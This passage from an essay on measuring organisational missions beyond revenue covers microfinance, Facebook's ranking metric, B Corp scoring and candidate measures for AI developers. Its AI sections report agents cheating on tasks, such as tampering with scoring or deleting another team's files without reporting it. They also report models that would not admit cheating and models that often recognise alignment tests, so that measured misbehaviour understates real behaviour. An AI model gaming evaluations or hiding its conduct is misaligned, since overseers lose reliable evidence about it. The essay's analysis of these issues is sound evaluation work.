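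Real organisations seldom pursue a target so completely. Their staff have consciences and other duties, their resources can grow, and work on one part of a mission can help another. The theorem therefore describes the eventual result of constant, unopposed pressure and does not estimate how quickly an organisation would reach it.

### Loan size as a measure of poverty

Microfinance lenders make small loans to people ordinary banks won't serve, and many say their mission is to reduce poverty. Finding out how poor each borrower is takes time and money, but every lender already knows the size of its loans, so lenders, donors and researchers came to treat small average loans as a sign that a lender was reaching the poor.

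USAID made this proxy official. GAO's *Microenterprise Development* (2003), a review by the US Congress's auditors, explains that USAID decided in 1994 to devote half of its money for very small businesses to the very poor, defined as people with incomes at least 50% below their country's poverty line. The agency counted loans averaging $300 or less as loans to the very poor. According to GAO, a congressional committee had recommended that limit in the late 1980s. In 2000, Congress wrote the policy into law, with limits of $1,000 in Europe and Eurasia, $400 in Latin America and $300 elsewhere.

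GAO found that people used loan size to measure whether loans reached the very poor, partly because it was easy to administer. It judged the measure inadequate because it assumed that small loans appeal only to the very poor. Most borrowers were clustered just above or below the poverty line. An earlier study in four countries had found that very poor people made up about 40% of clients in Bangladesh, but that lenders in Uganda, Bolivia and the Philippines reached only some very poor people or almost none.

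USAID, however, was close to its lending target by its own count. In *Written Congressional Testimony*, the consultant Woller (2006) said that 49% of the agency's lending funds in fiscal year 2004 had officially benefited the very poor. He called loan size no better than "a rough ballpark guess", since people who aren't poor also take small loans and a lender's own policy often determines the amount. He said many lenders claimed to reach the very poor without knowing whether they did.

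There is less evidence about how the measure changed lenders' behaviour. USAID officials told GAO that the 50% rule could weaken lenders financially, because small loans cost more to manage. The agency's office in Egypt did not offer loans aimed at the very poor until 1999, 11 years after its programme began. None of this shows that lenders cut the size of their loans to meet the target. The clearer harm was that USAID could report nearly meeting its target without knowing who its borrowers were.

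In 2003, Congress told USAID to develop at least two cheap ways of measuring borrowers' poverty directly. Woller had enthusiastically supported the idea, but by 2006 he thought it misguided. He doubted that a questionnaire designed with data from Uganda would work in Malawi, and he saw little point in distinguishing people living on $0.98 a day from those living on $1.08. He preferred to let each lender choose whom to serve and then hold it to account for reaching them.

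USAID's new tools were better than the cheap, inaccurate measure they replaced, but the agency did not pay to maintain them. Its *2018 Microenterprise Results Report* says it had not created or updated any since 2012 because it lacked resources. It calculated its figure for the very poor from seven projects worth $5.6 million, out of a $217 million programme, and only one of the seven used one of the tools. The law still set the limit for extreme poverty at $1.25 a day, although the international poverty line had risen to $1.90 in 2015.

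### Whether the lenders drifted

Researchers have used the same proxy, average loan size, to test whether commercial pressure drew lenders away from the poor. In *Microfinance mission drift?*, Mersland and Strøm (2010) found no increase in average loan size among 379 lenders in 74 countries between 1998 and 2008, although average income in developing countries almost doubled. Cull, Demirgüç-Kunt and Morduch, in *Financial Performance and Outreach*, also found little sign of drift in simple comparisons of 124 lenders.

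Both studies found signs of commercial pressure that did not show in the averages. In Mersland and Strøm's data, loans were larger where profit per client was higher, though costs per client had a stronger effect. Cull and colleagues found that lenders who dealt with individuals were the most profitable and lent $1,220 on average. Village banks, which lend through large groups, relied most on subsidies and lent about $150.

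Lenders that changed their legal form offer a more direct test. D'Espallier, Goedecke and colleagues (2016), in *From NGOs to banks*, followed 66 nonprofits that became companies with shareholders, and found that average loan size rose sharply. But borrowers also gained, because the change lowered interest rates by an estimated 3.9 percentage points. The researchers could not rule out mission drift. *Impact of the Increasing Adoption of a Commercial Approach on Microfinance Institutions*, which covers 2,102 lenders from 2002 to 2016, finds that commercial lenders had more borrowers and larger loans, and interprets the larger loans as drift.

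*On Mission Drift in Microfinance Institutions* (Armendáriz and Szafarz, 2011) warns that a lender's average loan can grow for reasons other than mission drift. The lender may offer more to customers who have repaid earlier loans, or it may use profits from better-off customers to serve more poor ones. Suppose a lender has 1,000 poor clients who borrow $100 each. It then takes on 500 better-off clients who borrow $1,000 each, and uses the profits to lend $100 each to another 200 poor people. Its average loan rises from $100 to about $365, which looks like severe drift, even though it now serves 20% more poor people.

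Microfinance lenders have a much clearer mission than "benefit humanity", but researchers with figures for thousands of them still could not agree on whether the lenders had drifted from it. This was partly because the researchers' main measure could not show whether a lender was abandoning the poor or subsidising them. Agreeing on a measure only because it is convenient is therefore not enough to settle a dispute about drift.

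### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In early 2018, Facebook changed how it ranked posts in its News Feed. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said the aim was to strengthen bonds between users and improve their well-being, The Wall Street Journal reported. This fitted the company's stated mission of connecting people. Facebook could not observe the strength of a friendship, so it used a measure called "meaningful social interactions". The measure gave points for likes, comments and replies to event invitations, and took into account how the people involved knew each other.

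Facebook also had a commercial reason for the change. Internal documents described in CNN Business' *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* show that engagement had been falling and that the company wanted to act fast. Fortune (2018) remarked that it would be up to Facebook to define what the new measure meant.

That autumn Jonah Peretti, the chief executive of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that divisive posts were doing best. Hagey and Horwitz (2021) report that one BuzzFeed post, about things that white people are "guilty of saying", received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments. Many of the comments came from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. News videos and articles about animals struggled to find an audience.

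Peretti had a financial interest in how Facebook ranked posts, but the company's own researchers had similar concerns. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, the researchers found that publishers and political parties were turning to outrage and sensationalism, which attracted comments and so spread further. Newser's *Facebook Tweaked Its News Feed, Saw 'Unhealthy Side Effects'* reports that parties in the European Union, Taiwan and India told Facebook that the change had forced them to be more negative.

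This was partly an adversarial failure, because publishers with their own aims learned what ranked highly. It may also have been an extremal failure, because a post with 20 comments is often a conversation between friends, while one with 16,000 is more likely to be a public quarrel.

Facebook defended the change, according to Fox Business' *Facebook defends 2018 algorithm changes, blames 'partisan divisions' on history*. The company had a point, since leaked memos and complaints cannot show how angry users would have been under the old ranking. But similar complaints from parties in several countries with very different politics are harder to dismiss.

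Facebook adjusted the measure slowly. Zuckerberg resisted some proposed fixes because he worried that they would reduce engagement, according to Newser. In 2021 the company began to give less weight to likely comments and shares when ranking political posts. The measure was supposed to serve the mission, but according to a 2019 internal note reported by KEYT, it had also quickly improved engagement, which helped the business. Facebook therefore had a commercial reason to keep it even after its researchers found that it was failing the mission.

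### B Lab's points total

B Lab certifies companies as "B Corps" if they meet its social and environmental standards. The certificate is a private label, separate from the legal status of public benefit corporation. Nearly 10,000 companies in about 100 countries hold it, according to B Lab.

Under the old standards, a company had to score at least 80 out of 200 points across five areas, with no minimum in any of them, as the law firm Linklaters explains. Using a total made it possible to judge very different businesses on one scale, so a software company that produced little waste and a brewery that treated its workers well could both qualify through their strengths. But a company could also perform terribly on human rights or climate change and still qualify if it did well elsewhere, as the trade magazine The Grocer points out. It is unclear how many companies took advantage of this.

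In 2025, B Lab replaced the total score with minimum requirements in seven areas. Just Food reports that these cover governance, climate action, wider environmental impact, treatment of workers, human rights, diversity and inclusion, and dealings with governments. A company can no longer make up for failing in one area by doing well in another.

The requirements also depend on a company's size, sector and region, and on a risk assessment that can lead to extra checks, according to B Lab's *The new B Corp Standards are here, and they mean (better) business*. B Lab says larger companies face more requirements and stricter verification.

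European Union law was another reason for the change. It now requires companies to have sustainability claims verified, and the law firm A&L Goodbody says B Lab's earlier certificate depended on what companies reported about themselves. Companies had until September 27, 2026 to certify under the new standards to keep using the label in the EU. It is too early to know whether the new standards have improved how companies behave.

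Minimum requirements also have drawbacks. Under the old system, a company that already treated its workers well could earn more points by treating them even better. Once a company meets a minimum, the requirement gives it no such reason to improve. B Lab also has to decide how high to set each minimum, and if it sets one low, the same companies may pass as before.

### What reduces the damage

Using several measures reduced surrogation in experiments by Choi and colleagues, and it can also reveal changes that a single measure would miss. Mersland and Strøm examined loan size, group lending, rural lending and the focus on women. Loan size showed little change, but the other measures showed more lending to groups and in rural areas, and less preference for female clients. Woller suggested combining such measures in a scorecard so that the strengths of one make up for the weaknesses of another.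 However, a scorecard that produces a single total can bring back the problem B Lab had with its points.

Minimum levels protect the parts of a mission that a target leaves out. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's website example, if a rule keeps diversity and well-being at 4 or more, the agent raises revenue and engagement quality to about 5.8 each. The total value is then 19.7, close to the best possible 20. If the minimums are only 1, the total is 16. The rule works only if someone can tell when diversity or well-being has fallen too low, but this is easier than measuring either exactly.

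An outside audit makes figures more trustworthy. Mersland and Strøm used data from rating agencies because they judged it more reliable than lenders' own reports. But an auditor who checks that a figure is correct doesn't establish that it is a good measure of the mission. She could confirm that every loan was under $300 without learning whether any of the borrowers was poor. Facebook's counts of comments may likewise have been accurate without showing whether the company was fulfilling its mission.

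Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model also supports replacing measures regularly. If a person revises the agent's target at short intervals to cover whatever now matters most to her, each round leaves her better off, provided the agent doesn't waste resources or change the world faster than she can respond. This holds until more things matter equally to her than the target can include. On the website, the designers should have stopped at the even split. Real organisations tend to revise their measures much more slowly. Congress ordered a replacement for loan size nine years after USAID adopted its policy, and USAID later let the replacement go out of date. An organisation that plans to revise its measures therefore needs to set aside money and staff to do it.

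People have one less reason to game a measure if their pay doesn't depend on it. The bonus in Akinyele's water plant experiment had a large effect on choices, and Manheim and Garrabrant's cobra effects all begin with an incentive attached to a measure. But few field studies compare the same mission measure with and without a bonus. Facebook's ranking also distorted publishers' behaviour even though they received no bonus, because they wanted the attention it could bring. Grants, certificates and promotions can have the same effect. And if a company stops paying for mission results but still pays for revenue, the mission becomes even less rewarding by comparison.

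### Is a flawed measure worse than none?

The best argument for using a flawed measure is that people will judge their decisions by revenue if they have no other measure. In the website example, if the agent pursues revenue alone, revenue rises to 10 and the other three quantities fall to zero, so the total value is 10. Adding engagement quality to the target raises the total to 14.1, and adding diversity as well raises it to 17.3, even though both targets are still incomplete.

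This assumes that the measure of engagement quality is accurate. Suppose instead that some of the 7.1 points come from worthless engagement, such as comments from people insulting each other. The total still exceeds 10 if more than about 41% of the measured quality is real. Below that, the company would have done better to pursue revenue alone, because it has used up its users' attention on worthless engagement. By this reasoning, a mission measure can be quite inaccurate and still do some good, but one that rewards harmful behaviour may be worse than having no measure.

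Critics can also use a flawed measure to test an organisation's claims. GAO could challenge USAID's claims about the very poor because the law set a target and specified how to count. USAID's programmes to support small businesses, unlike its lending, had no common measure of poverty. They reported that 15% of their funds benefited the very poor. Woller thought little of loan size as a measure, but he thought even less of this figure, which he called "a complete stab in the dark".

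A flawed measure can be worse than none, because some people protect a mission without one. If the website's managers would have used their judgement to keep an even split, for a total value of 20, a target that covers only half of what matters will do damage. A figure for public benefit can also end useful arguments, because managers can cite it instead of explaining why they think a product is good for people. Surrogation makes this worse, because they may come to believe that the figure settles the matter.

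A company may also choose the mission measure that suits its business. Facebook, for example, chose a measure of human connection that rewarded activity on Facebook. Such a measure usually rises with revenue, so it does little to counterbalance revenue as a goal. It may even do harm by letting the company describe commercial growth as progress on its mission.

The value of a flawed measure therefore depends mostly on how people would decide without it. A small charity whose staff know the people they help may do better to rely on their judgement. A company that already reports its revenue every quarter and pays its managers in shares relies less on judgement, so even a rough measure of its mission would probably help. The measure would be most useful if it could get worse while revenue rose, since only then could it show that revenue growth was no longer serving the mission.

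## What could an AI developer measure besides revenue?

An AI developer could measure how much it spends on safety, how its models behave, how capable they are, and what happens to the people who use them. Spending is the easiest to count, but it is weak evidence that humanity benefits. Effects on people relate much more directly to the mission, but measuring them takes long trials that companies have little reason to pay for. Tests of models and grades for companies already exist and are fairly cheap, though a developer can improve its results without becoming safer.

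### Computing power for safety

In July 2023, OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems smarter than people. It created a team called Superalignment for this work and gave it four years. The promise seemed easy to check, because a company knows how many chips it has and who is using them.

Ten months later, Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI had never kept its promise to give the team 20% of its computing power. About half a dozen people familiar with the team said that OpenAI's leadership repeatedly turned down its requests for chips and that it never got close to 20%. By then, Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led the team, had resigned, and OpenAI had disbanded it. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1% to 2%, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI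 actually spent*.

OpenAI later described the pledge as covering AI safety over several years, which could include the work of more than one team. The pledge's terms were loose enough to allow that reading. Quartz reports that, according to one person, OpenAI never made clear whether it meant 20% each year for four years or 5% a year.

The baseline matters even more than the schedule. Suppose a company promises safety work a fixed amount of computing power each year, equal to 5% of what the company has at the start, and its total computing power then triples every year. Safety work would get 5% of the total in the first year but only about 0.2% in the fourth, even though the company had kept its promise.

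In September 2026, Anthropic proposed three measures for the whole industry: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* reports that safety work took about 6% of Anthropic's research computing from July 13 to 20. Anthropic published this share but has not promised to maintain any particular level. A single week is also a small sample, and a company that chooses which week to report can choose a favorable one.

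In *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, Wheatley (2026) quotes the company as calling computing power "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. Verifying it still requires access to a developer's internal information. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations about as much access as its own risk assessors have.

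A company could game the figure most easily by relabeling other work as safety. Testing whether a model can break into a bank's computers helps a safety team, but it also shows engineers what to improve. In August 2026, OpenAI said new safety monitoring added about 20% to its computing costs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). If monitoring counted, a company could come close to a 20% pledge without doing any of the research Superalignment was supposed to do.

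Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, try to make relabelling harder. They want to limit the computing power that companies spend on making models more capable, and they would rather count some harmless work toward the limit than miss work that improves capabilities. They reject the simplest rule, which would count everything an AI company does, because it would leave companies no spare computing power for safety research. They would exempt narrow safety work, but would drop the exemption if it proved too hard to judge which work qualifies.

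Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log every job on their chips, including who ran it, for how long, and on which model and data. They don't think logs would be enough if companies were trying to cheat, but they argue that stricter auditing could limit the error to about 6%. That is accurate enough to detect the slowdown in their example, which cuts capability research from 66% of computing power to 20%, but a change in a safety share as small as Anthropic's could easily go undetected.

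Even an accurately reported share of computing power spent on safety does not show where that power came from. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that can take it from either customers or capability research. Taking it from research delays new capabilities, which gives safety researchers more time, whereas taking it from customers causes no delay. In the main version of the model, early safety work with computing power taken from customers lowers a 75% risk of catastrophe to 51% and a 25% risk to 14%.

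Those starting risks are assumptions, so the results are more useful for comparing policies than for making predictions. One comparison supports fixed pledges because, in most cases, committing a share to safety research before anyone knows how well it works has little downside. The exception is when safety work also makes models more capable, and companies have the most reason to label that kind of work as safety.

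A company could count its safety staff instead of chips, which is easier and requires no logs. But it could raise the count by renaming a team, and 50 researchers without chips may achieve less than 10 who have them.

### Money for public purposes

The OpenAI Foundation's grants are another possible measure of the mission. The foundation announced $40.5 million for 208 American nonprofits in 2025, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) reports. That was about 0.03% of the value of its shares in OpenAI, which were then worth roughly $130 billion.

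The plans for 2026 were much larger. In March, the foundation's chair wrote that it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the next year on curing diseases, jobs and the economy, protecting society against new dangers from AI, and community programmes (Taylor, 2026, *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*). This includes the first part of a $25 billion commitment. A billion dollars is still less than 1% of the foundation's $130 billion in assets. American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5% of their assets a year, which here would be $6.5 billion. That rule does not apply to OpenAI's foundation, and a new organisation that spent that much in its first year would probably waste some of it.

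Taylor gives dollar amounts but no results by which to judge the spending. For Alzheimer's disease, the foundation plans to help researchers map how the disease develops and find early signs of it. It could promise to report how many outside laboratories use the data it pays for, or whether a new test predicts who will develop the disease. Without such reports, the foundation could spend the full $25 billion without outsiders knowing what the money had achieved.

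Spending is also easy to inflate. A company can value free access to its own products at list price and call it a donation, or fund charities that then buy its subscriptions. OpenAI's foundation has a programme to help nonprofits use AI, so a careful report would list separately any grant money that returns to OpenAI. Like Anthropic's proposed fund, the foundation also becomes richer when the company's share price rises.

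### Scoreboards for model behaviour

Outsiders can test a model without seeing a company's accounts. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched a public scoreboard, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, with 17 tests of how easily people can misuse AI models and how the models behave while working for users. One test measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a cheating test with 25 scenarios in 11 simulated workplaces. Gray Swan runs each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, crosses a boundary it was supposed to respect, or reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose. For example, one agent that was asked to free up space in a shared file store deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using and didn't report it.

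OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. An older Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, cheated in 62.8%. A gap of a few tenths of a percentage point probably means little, but the gap between 0.8% and 62.8% would matter to anyone choosing an agent.

A test of whether a model cheats on low-stakes tasks is mainly useful as a warning about more serious work, as the title of Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026) suggests. Cheating rates also depend heavily on the tasks. Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that when the UK government's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on computer security tasks, all five cheated and most would not admit it when asked.

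A developer could game a scoreboard by training its models on the test questions, so Gray Swan keeps its questions private. A developer can still write similar questions and train on those. This training serves the measure's purpose if it makes agents more honest everywhere, but it is gaming if they become honest only in situations that resemble the test, because the score then improves without any benefit to customers.

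### When a model suspects a test

Advanced models can often tell that a situation is artificial. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

Suppose a model cheats on 1% of the tasks it treats as likely tests and 20% of the rest. If it treats 96% of test cases this way, its measured cheating rate is about 1.8%. If it treats only 10% of its real work this way, its true rate there is about 18%. The measured rate would be accurate for the test but only about a tenth of the rate in real work.

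The Institute's figure does not show that models behave differently when they suspect a test, since a model can suspect one and still act as it otherwise would. Developers could compare behaviour with and without suspicion, but if the model suspects a test in 96% of cases, there are few others to compare. They could look at records of real work instead. They hold those records themselves, though, and customers may not want anyone else to read them.

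### Safety scores that follow capability

Some tests labelled "safety" mostly measure how capable a model is. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) gave each of dozens of language models a single score based on ordinary capability tests, then checked how closely results on various safety tests followed that score. Several followed it closely, including results on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. A company could therefore train a larger model and announce progress on safety without doing any safety work.

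A score's correlation with model capability is not always a problem. If larger models do repeat fewer misconceptions, their users are better off, whatever the cause. The correlation is more of a problem when a developer uses the score to measure progress on its mission, because a score that rises with capability will usually rise with revenue too.

Gray Swan's cheating test seems less open to this objection. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon are both advanced models, and the tracker's reports on them are dated one day apart, yet Gemini cheated ten times as often. This is only one comparison, but it suggests that a developer's training choices affect cheating separately from capability.

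### A limit based on prediction

OpenAI's leaders have proposed measuring a model's capability by its perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text, and using it to decide when development should wait.

A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each point it gives every possible next token a probability. After "The capital of France is", a good model might give "Paris" a probability of 95% and a poor one 10%. The penalty for each token is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. In this example it is about 0.05 for the good model and 2.3 for the poor one. The average penalty over a long text is the loss:

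loss = −(1/N) Σ ln p(tokenᵢ | all earlier tokens)

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss per token. A model with a perplexity of 4 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Researchers often report the loss and call it perplexity because the two rise and fall together.

*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and that OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability that the model gave to the correct token rose from about 37% to more than 45%. Over the period of this seemingly modest rise, models went from fluent conversation to results on unsolved mathematical problems.

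Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, argues in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that developers should use this number to compare their models and agree on a limit, which they would promise not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible condition for crossing it is a successor to today's monitoring tools, which read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. He expects further transformative abilities to appear at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70, but does not claim to know what they will be.

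On November 30, Altman and Brockman backed limits on how far AI can surpass human intelligence. They would let the limits loosen as safety methods improve, but did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Until those details are set, a company cannot violate the proposal.

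### The case against a perplexity limit

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He shares Anthropic's loss figures and calls loss an excellent research tool, but gives three reasons why it would make a poor limit.

The most serious problem with measuring loss is that it covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. During the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model practises tasks such as coding and is rewarded for doing them well. This can make it far more capable with almost no change in loss. Kaplan compares OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports these figures.

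| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan is also concerned that developers could game the measure. Developers normally want a low loss, so they have no reason to distort it. Under a limit, they would want to report a high loss. Kaplan argues that changes to training could, at almost no cost, make the loss look worse without weakening the model, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

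He also worries that a limit meant to make AI safer would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of models pursuing the wrong aims. Anthropic has thousands of practice environments for this kind of training and evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents.

Loss is also hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total penalty of 1,300. If one divides the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,800, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.72, so the second appears to be much closer to the limit. Dividing the total penalty by the number of letters instead would fix this, but the companies would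 also have to use the same text and keep it out of their training data.

These objections weaken the proposal but don't make it worthless. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates that freely downloadable models with the same loss improved about half as fast as the best such models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If this also holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a strict limit could slow progress by roughly half at most, which would still be a large effect. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks perplexity leaves out at least half of what matters but is still well worth publishing.

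Kaplan would track three things besides loss: the capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Together, these measures would be harder to game than loss alone, because a company that inflated its loss would still have to explain a high capability score. But they would take more work to check, and companies would have to agree on what to do when the measures conflicted.

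A company could also report how long it delays work on its models for safety reasons. Faisal reports that Anthropic delayed training its next model by six weeks in late November, and OpenAI says it paused work on its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". The length of a delay is easy to measure, but the reason for it is much harder to check, so a delay caused by a software fault could be attributed to caution.

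### Effects on people

Capability can help or harm people, so none of these measures shows whether humanity is better off. OpenAI's user targets come closer because they count people, but they don't show whether people benefit from the product or just use it out of habit. To measure access, a company could, for instance, report what share of its users live in poor countries and whether they get the same model as paying customers in California. It could game this measure by giving millions of people a free version too weak to be much use.

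Wellbeing is harder to measure. Gray Swan tests models for sycophancy and for "dark patterns", tricks that steer people against their own interests. Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen scored 17.0% on the sycophancy test and 30.7% on the dark patterns test. These tests measure how a model behaves, so someone would still have to find out how users' lives change.

In 2025, researchers at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab tried to measure how ChatGPT affects its users' well-being. They asked 981 people to use it every day for four weeks and randomly assigned them to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. People who spent more time with it were lonelier and more dependent on it by the end. But participants chose how long to spend, so loneliness may have led them to use it more. Everyone also had the chatbot, so the researchers could not tell whether people would have been better off without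 it.

An AI company could pay a random group of users to stop using its product, then compare their wellbeing with that of users who continue. Hunt Allcott and colleagues ran this kind of trial with Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 US elections, and the people paid to leave the site reported slightly better wellbeing than those who stayed. An AI company's trial would need thousands of participants and should follow them for much longer than a month, because a flattering chatbot may make people happier at first. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o is a reason not to rely on asking users whether they like the product.

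To measure economic gain, Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up generative AI for a month. The average was $98. Across 82 million adult users, that is about $97 billion a year, most of which is not in any company's revenue. However, someone who depends on a product may demand a lot to give it up even if it harms them. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found that students wanted $59 to leave TikTok on their own for four weeks, but would have paid $28 for everyone at their university to leave together.

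No single organisation can collect all of this data. The developer has records of how people use its models and can randomly assign them different versions, but it has a stake in the results. Universities are more independent and can follow people who stop using the product. Only a government statistics office is likely to notice changes in the wages of people who never used the product, and it would struggle to identify which company was responsible.

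### Grades for companies

Outsiders can grade a company's conduct instead of measuring its effects. In the July 2025 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, independent experts graded seven companies on 33 indicators, such as whether they test for dangerous abilities and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic received the best overall grade, a C+, while OpenAI received a C and Google DeepMind a C−. No company got higher than a D for its plans to keep control of AI as capable as people.

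These grades show that an index can rate companies poorly even when their revenue is growing fast. But the experts relied largely on published documents and the companies' answers to a survey, so a developer could raise its grade by writing a better policy without following it any more closely. The graders also have to decide how much each indicator counts, which is a judgement about what "responsibly" means.

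Giving outside evaluators better access would help, though the public may not see the results. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), includes its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers move faster, which is a fair concern. METR was allowed to disclose that evidence had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. Readers still have to trust METR, but that is better than relying on the company's account of itself.

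### Comparing the candidates

| Measure | Closeness to the mission | Cost | Easy way to game it | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power for safety | Low | Moderate, mainly for audits | Relabel other work as safety | Only with access to internal logs |
| Money for public purposes | Low, unless it includes results | The money itself | Fund the company's own customers | Amounts yes, results only with further study |
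| Tests of model behaviour | Fair for "responsibly", low for "benefit" | Low | Train for the test | Yes, by running their own tests |
| Perplexity limit | Low, but it may prevent a disaster | Low to report, high to obey | Make the loss look worse | Only with access to the raw model |
| Trials of effects on users | High for users, low for everyone else | High | Ask too soon, or ask only happy users | Yes, if outsiders run the trial |
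| Safety index | Fair for "responsibly" | Low | Publish better documents | Partly |

A board that could choose only two of these measures would probably learn most from a yearly trial of effects on users and an audited share of computing power for safety. Only the trial could show directly that a profitable product was making its users worse off. The trial is slow, but the share of computing power could reveal a change in priorities within a few months. Tests of behaviour would add little expense because outsiders already run them. A company would try to stay within a perplexity limit rather than raise a score, and unless rivals agreed to the limit too, it would lose nearly as much by keeping to it as by stopping alone.

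## How specific should a binding mission be?

A binding mission should probably be precise about who decides, how they decide and what they must disclose, while leaving the goal itself broad. Precise terms are easier to enforce, but they can hold an organisation to the wrong thing when circumstances change. Broad terms avoid this problem, though they usually let the people whose conduct is in question judge what the terms require. Anthropic has had both problems with its safety policy, which it has revised eight times since 2023.

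### Rules and standards

A law can require people to drive no faster than 55 miles per hour, or to drive at a reasonable speed. The speed limit is a rule, because it fixes in advance what counts as a breach. The duty to drive reasonably is a standard, because a judge decides later what was reasonable. A limit of 55 bars a careful driver from going faster on an empty road, yet permits 50 in thick fog. A judge applying a standard can take the fog into account, but drivers can't be sure in advance what the judge will decide.

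Kaplow (1992) argues in *Rules Versus Standards* that rules usually take more work to create, because somebody has to decide their content beforehand. Standards usually take more work to use, because people have to guess what they require and a judge has to interpret them in each case. A rule therefore makes more sense when the same situation comes up often.

Suppose it costs $2 million to develop a good rule for testing whether AI models can help people make biological weapons. Without the rule, each release costs an extra $100,000 in expert argument, so the rule pays for itself after 20 releases. If companies release 10 such models a year and the rule lasts five years, it saves a net $3 million. If the test is out of date after one year, the rule loses $1 million. On cost alone, rapid change in AI favours standards over rules.

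But Kaplow also argues that people are more likely to follow a command when they can easily find out what it requires. An engineer can check a rule the night before a launch, but she has to predict someone else's verdict to apply a standard. Standards are also easier to manipulate. A company knows better than any judge what a precaution would have cost, so it can exaggerate the cost afterwards to make skipping it look reasonable.

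Kaplow writes about laws, which lawmakers usually want people to obey. A company writes its own mission, and it may prefer a standard because outsiders do most of the work of figuring out what it means.

### Gaps in contracts

The economists Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore developed the theory of incomplete contracts from the 1980s onward. It starts from the observation that no long-term contract covers everything. The parties can't foresee every event, can't describe some of those they do foresee, and can't prove others to a court. It therefore matters who has the right to decide in the cases the contract leaves out, and normally that is the owner of the property.

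Suppose a bakery agrees to buy flour from the mill next door for ten years, and after five years its customers start asking for gluten-free bread. If the contract doesn't mention gluten-free flour, the mill's owner decides whether to make it and can demand a high price. A baker who expects this may buy the mill or refuse a ten-year contract.

A vaguer mission leaves more of the important decisions to whoever controls the board at the time. At Anthropic, that means the founders and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. A company that keeps its mission vague therefore needs to take more care over who controls its board.

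Hart and Moore later argued that loose contracts also cause resentment, because each side comes to expect the best outcome the wording allows, and people who get less put in less effort. Something similar happened at OpenAI in 2023, when directors thought the mission permitted the company's collapse and employees thought it required saving the company. A more specific mission would also have disappointed one side, but it would have done so before the crisis.

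### One promise written four ways

An AI company that wants to promise not to release an unsafe model could word the promise in any of these ways:

- **Aim:** "We aim never to release an unsafe model."
- **Outside judgement:** "We will release a model only if an independent panel finds it acceptably safe."
- **Test trigger:** "If a model scores above 60% on a named test of biological weapons knowledge, we will not release it until named safeguards are in place."
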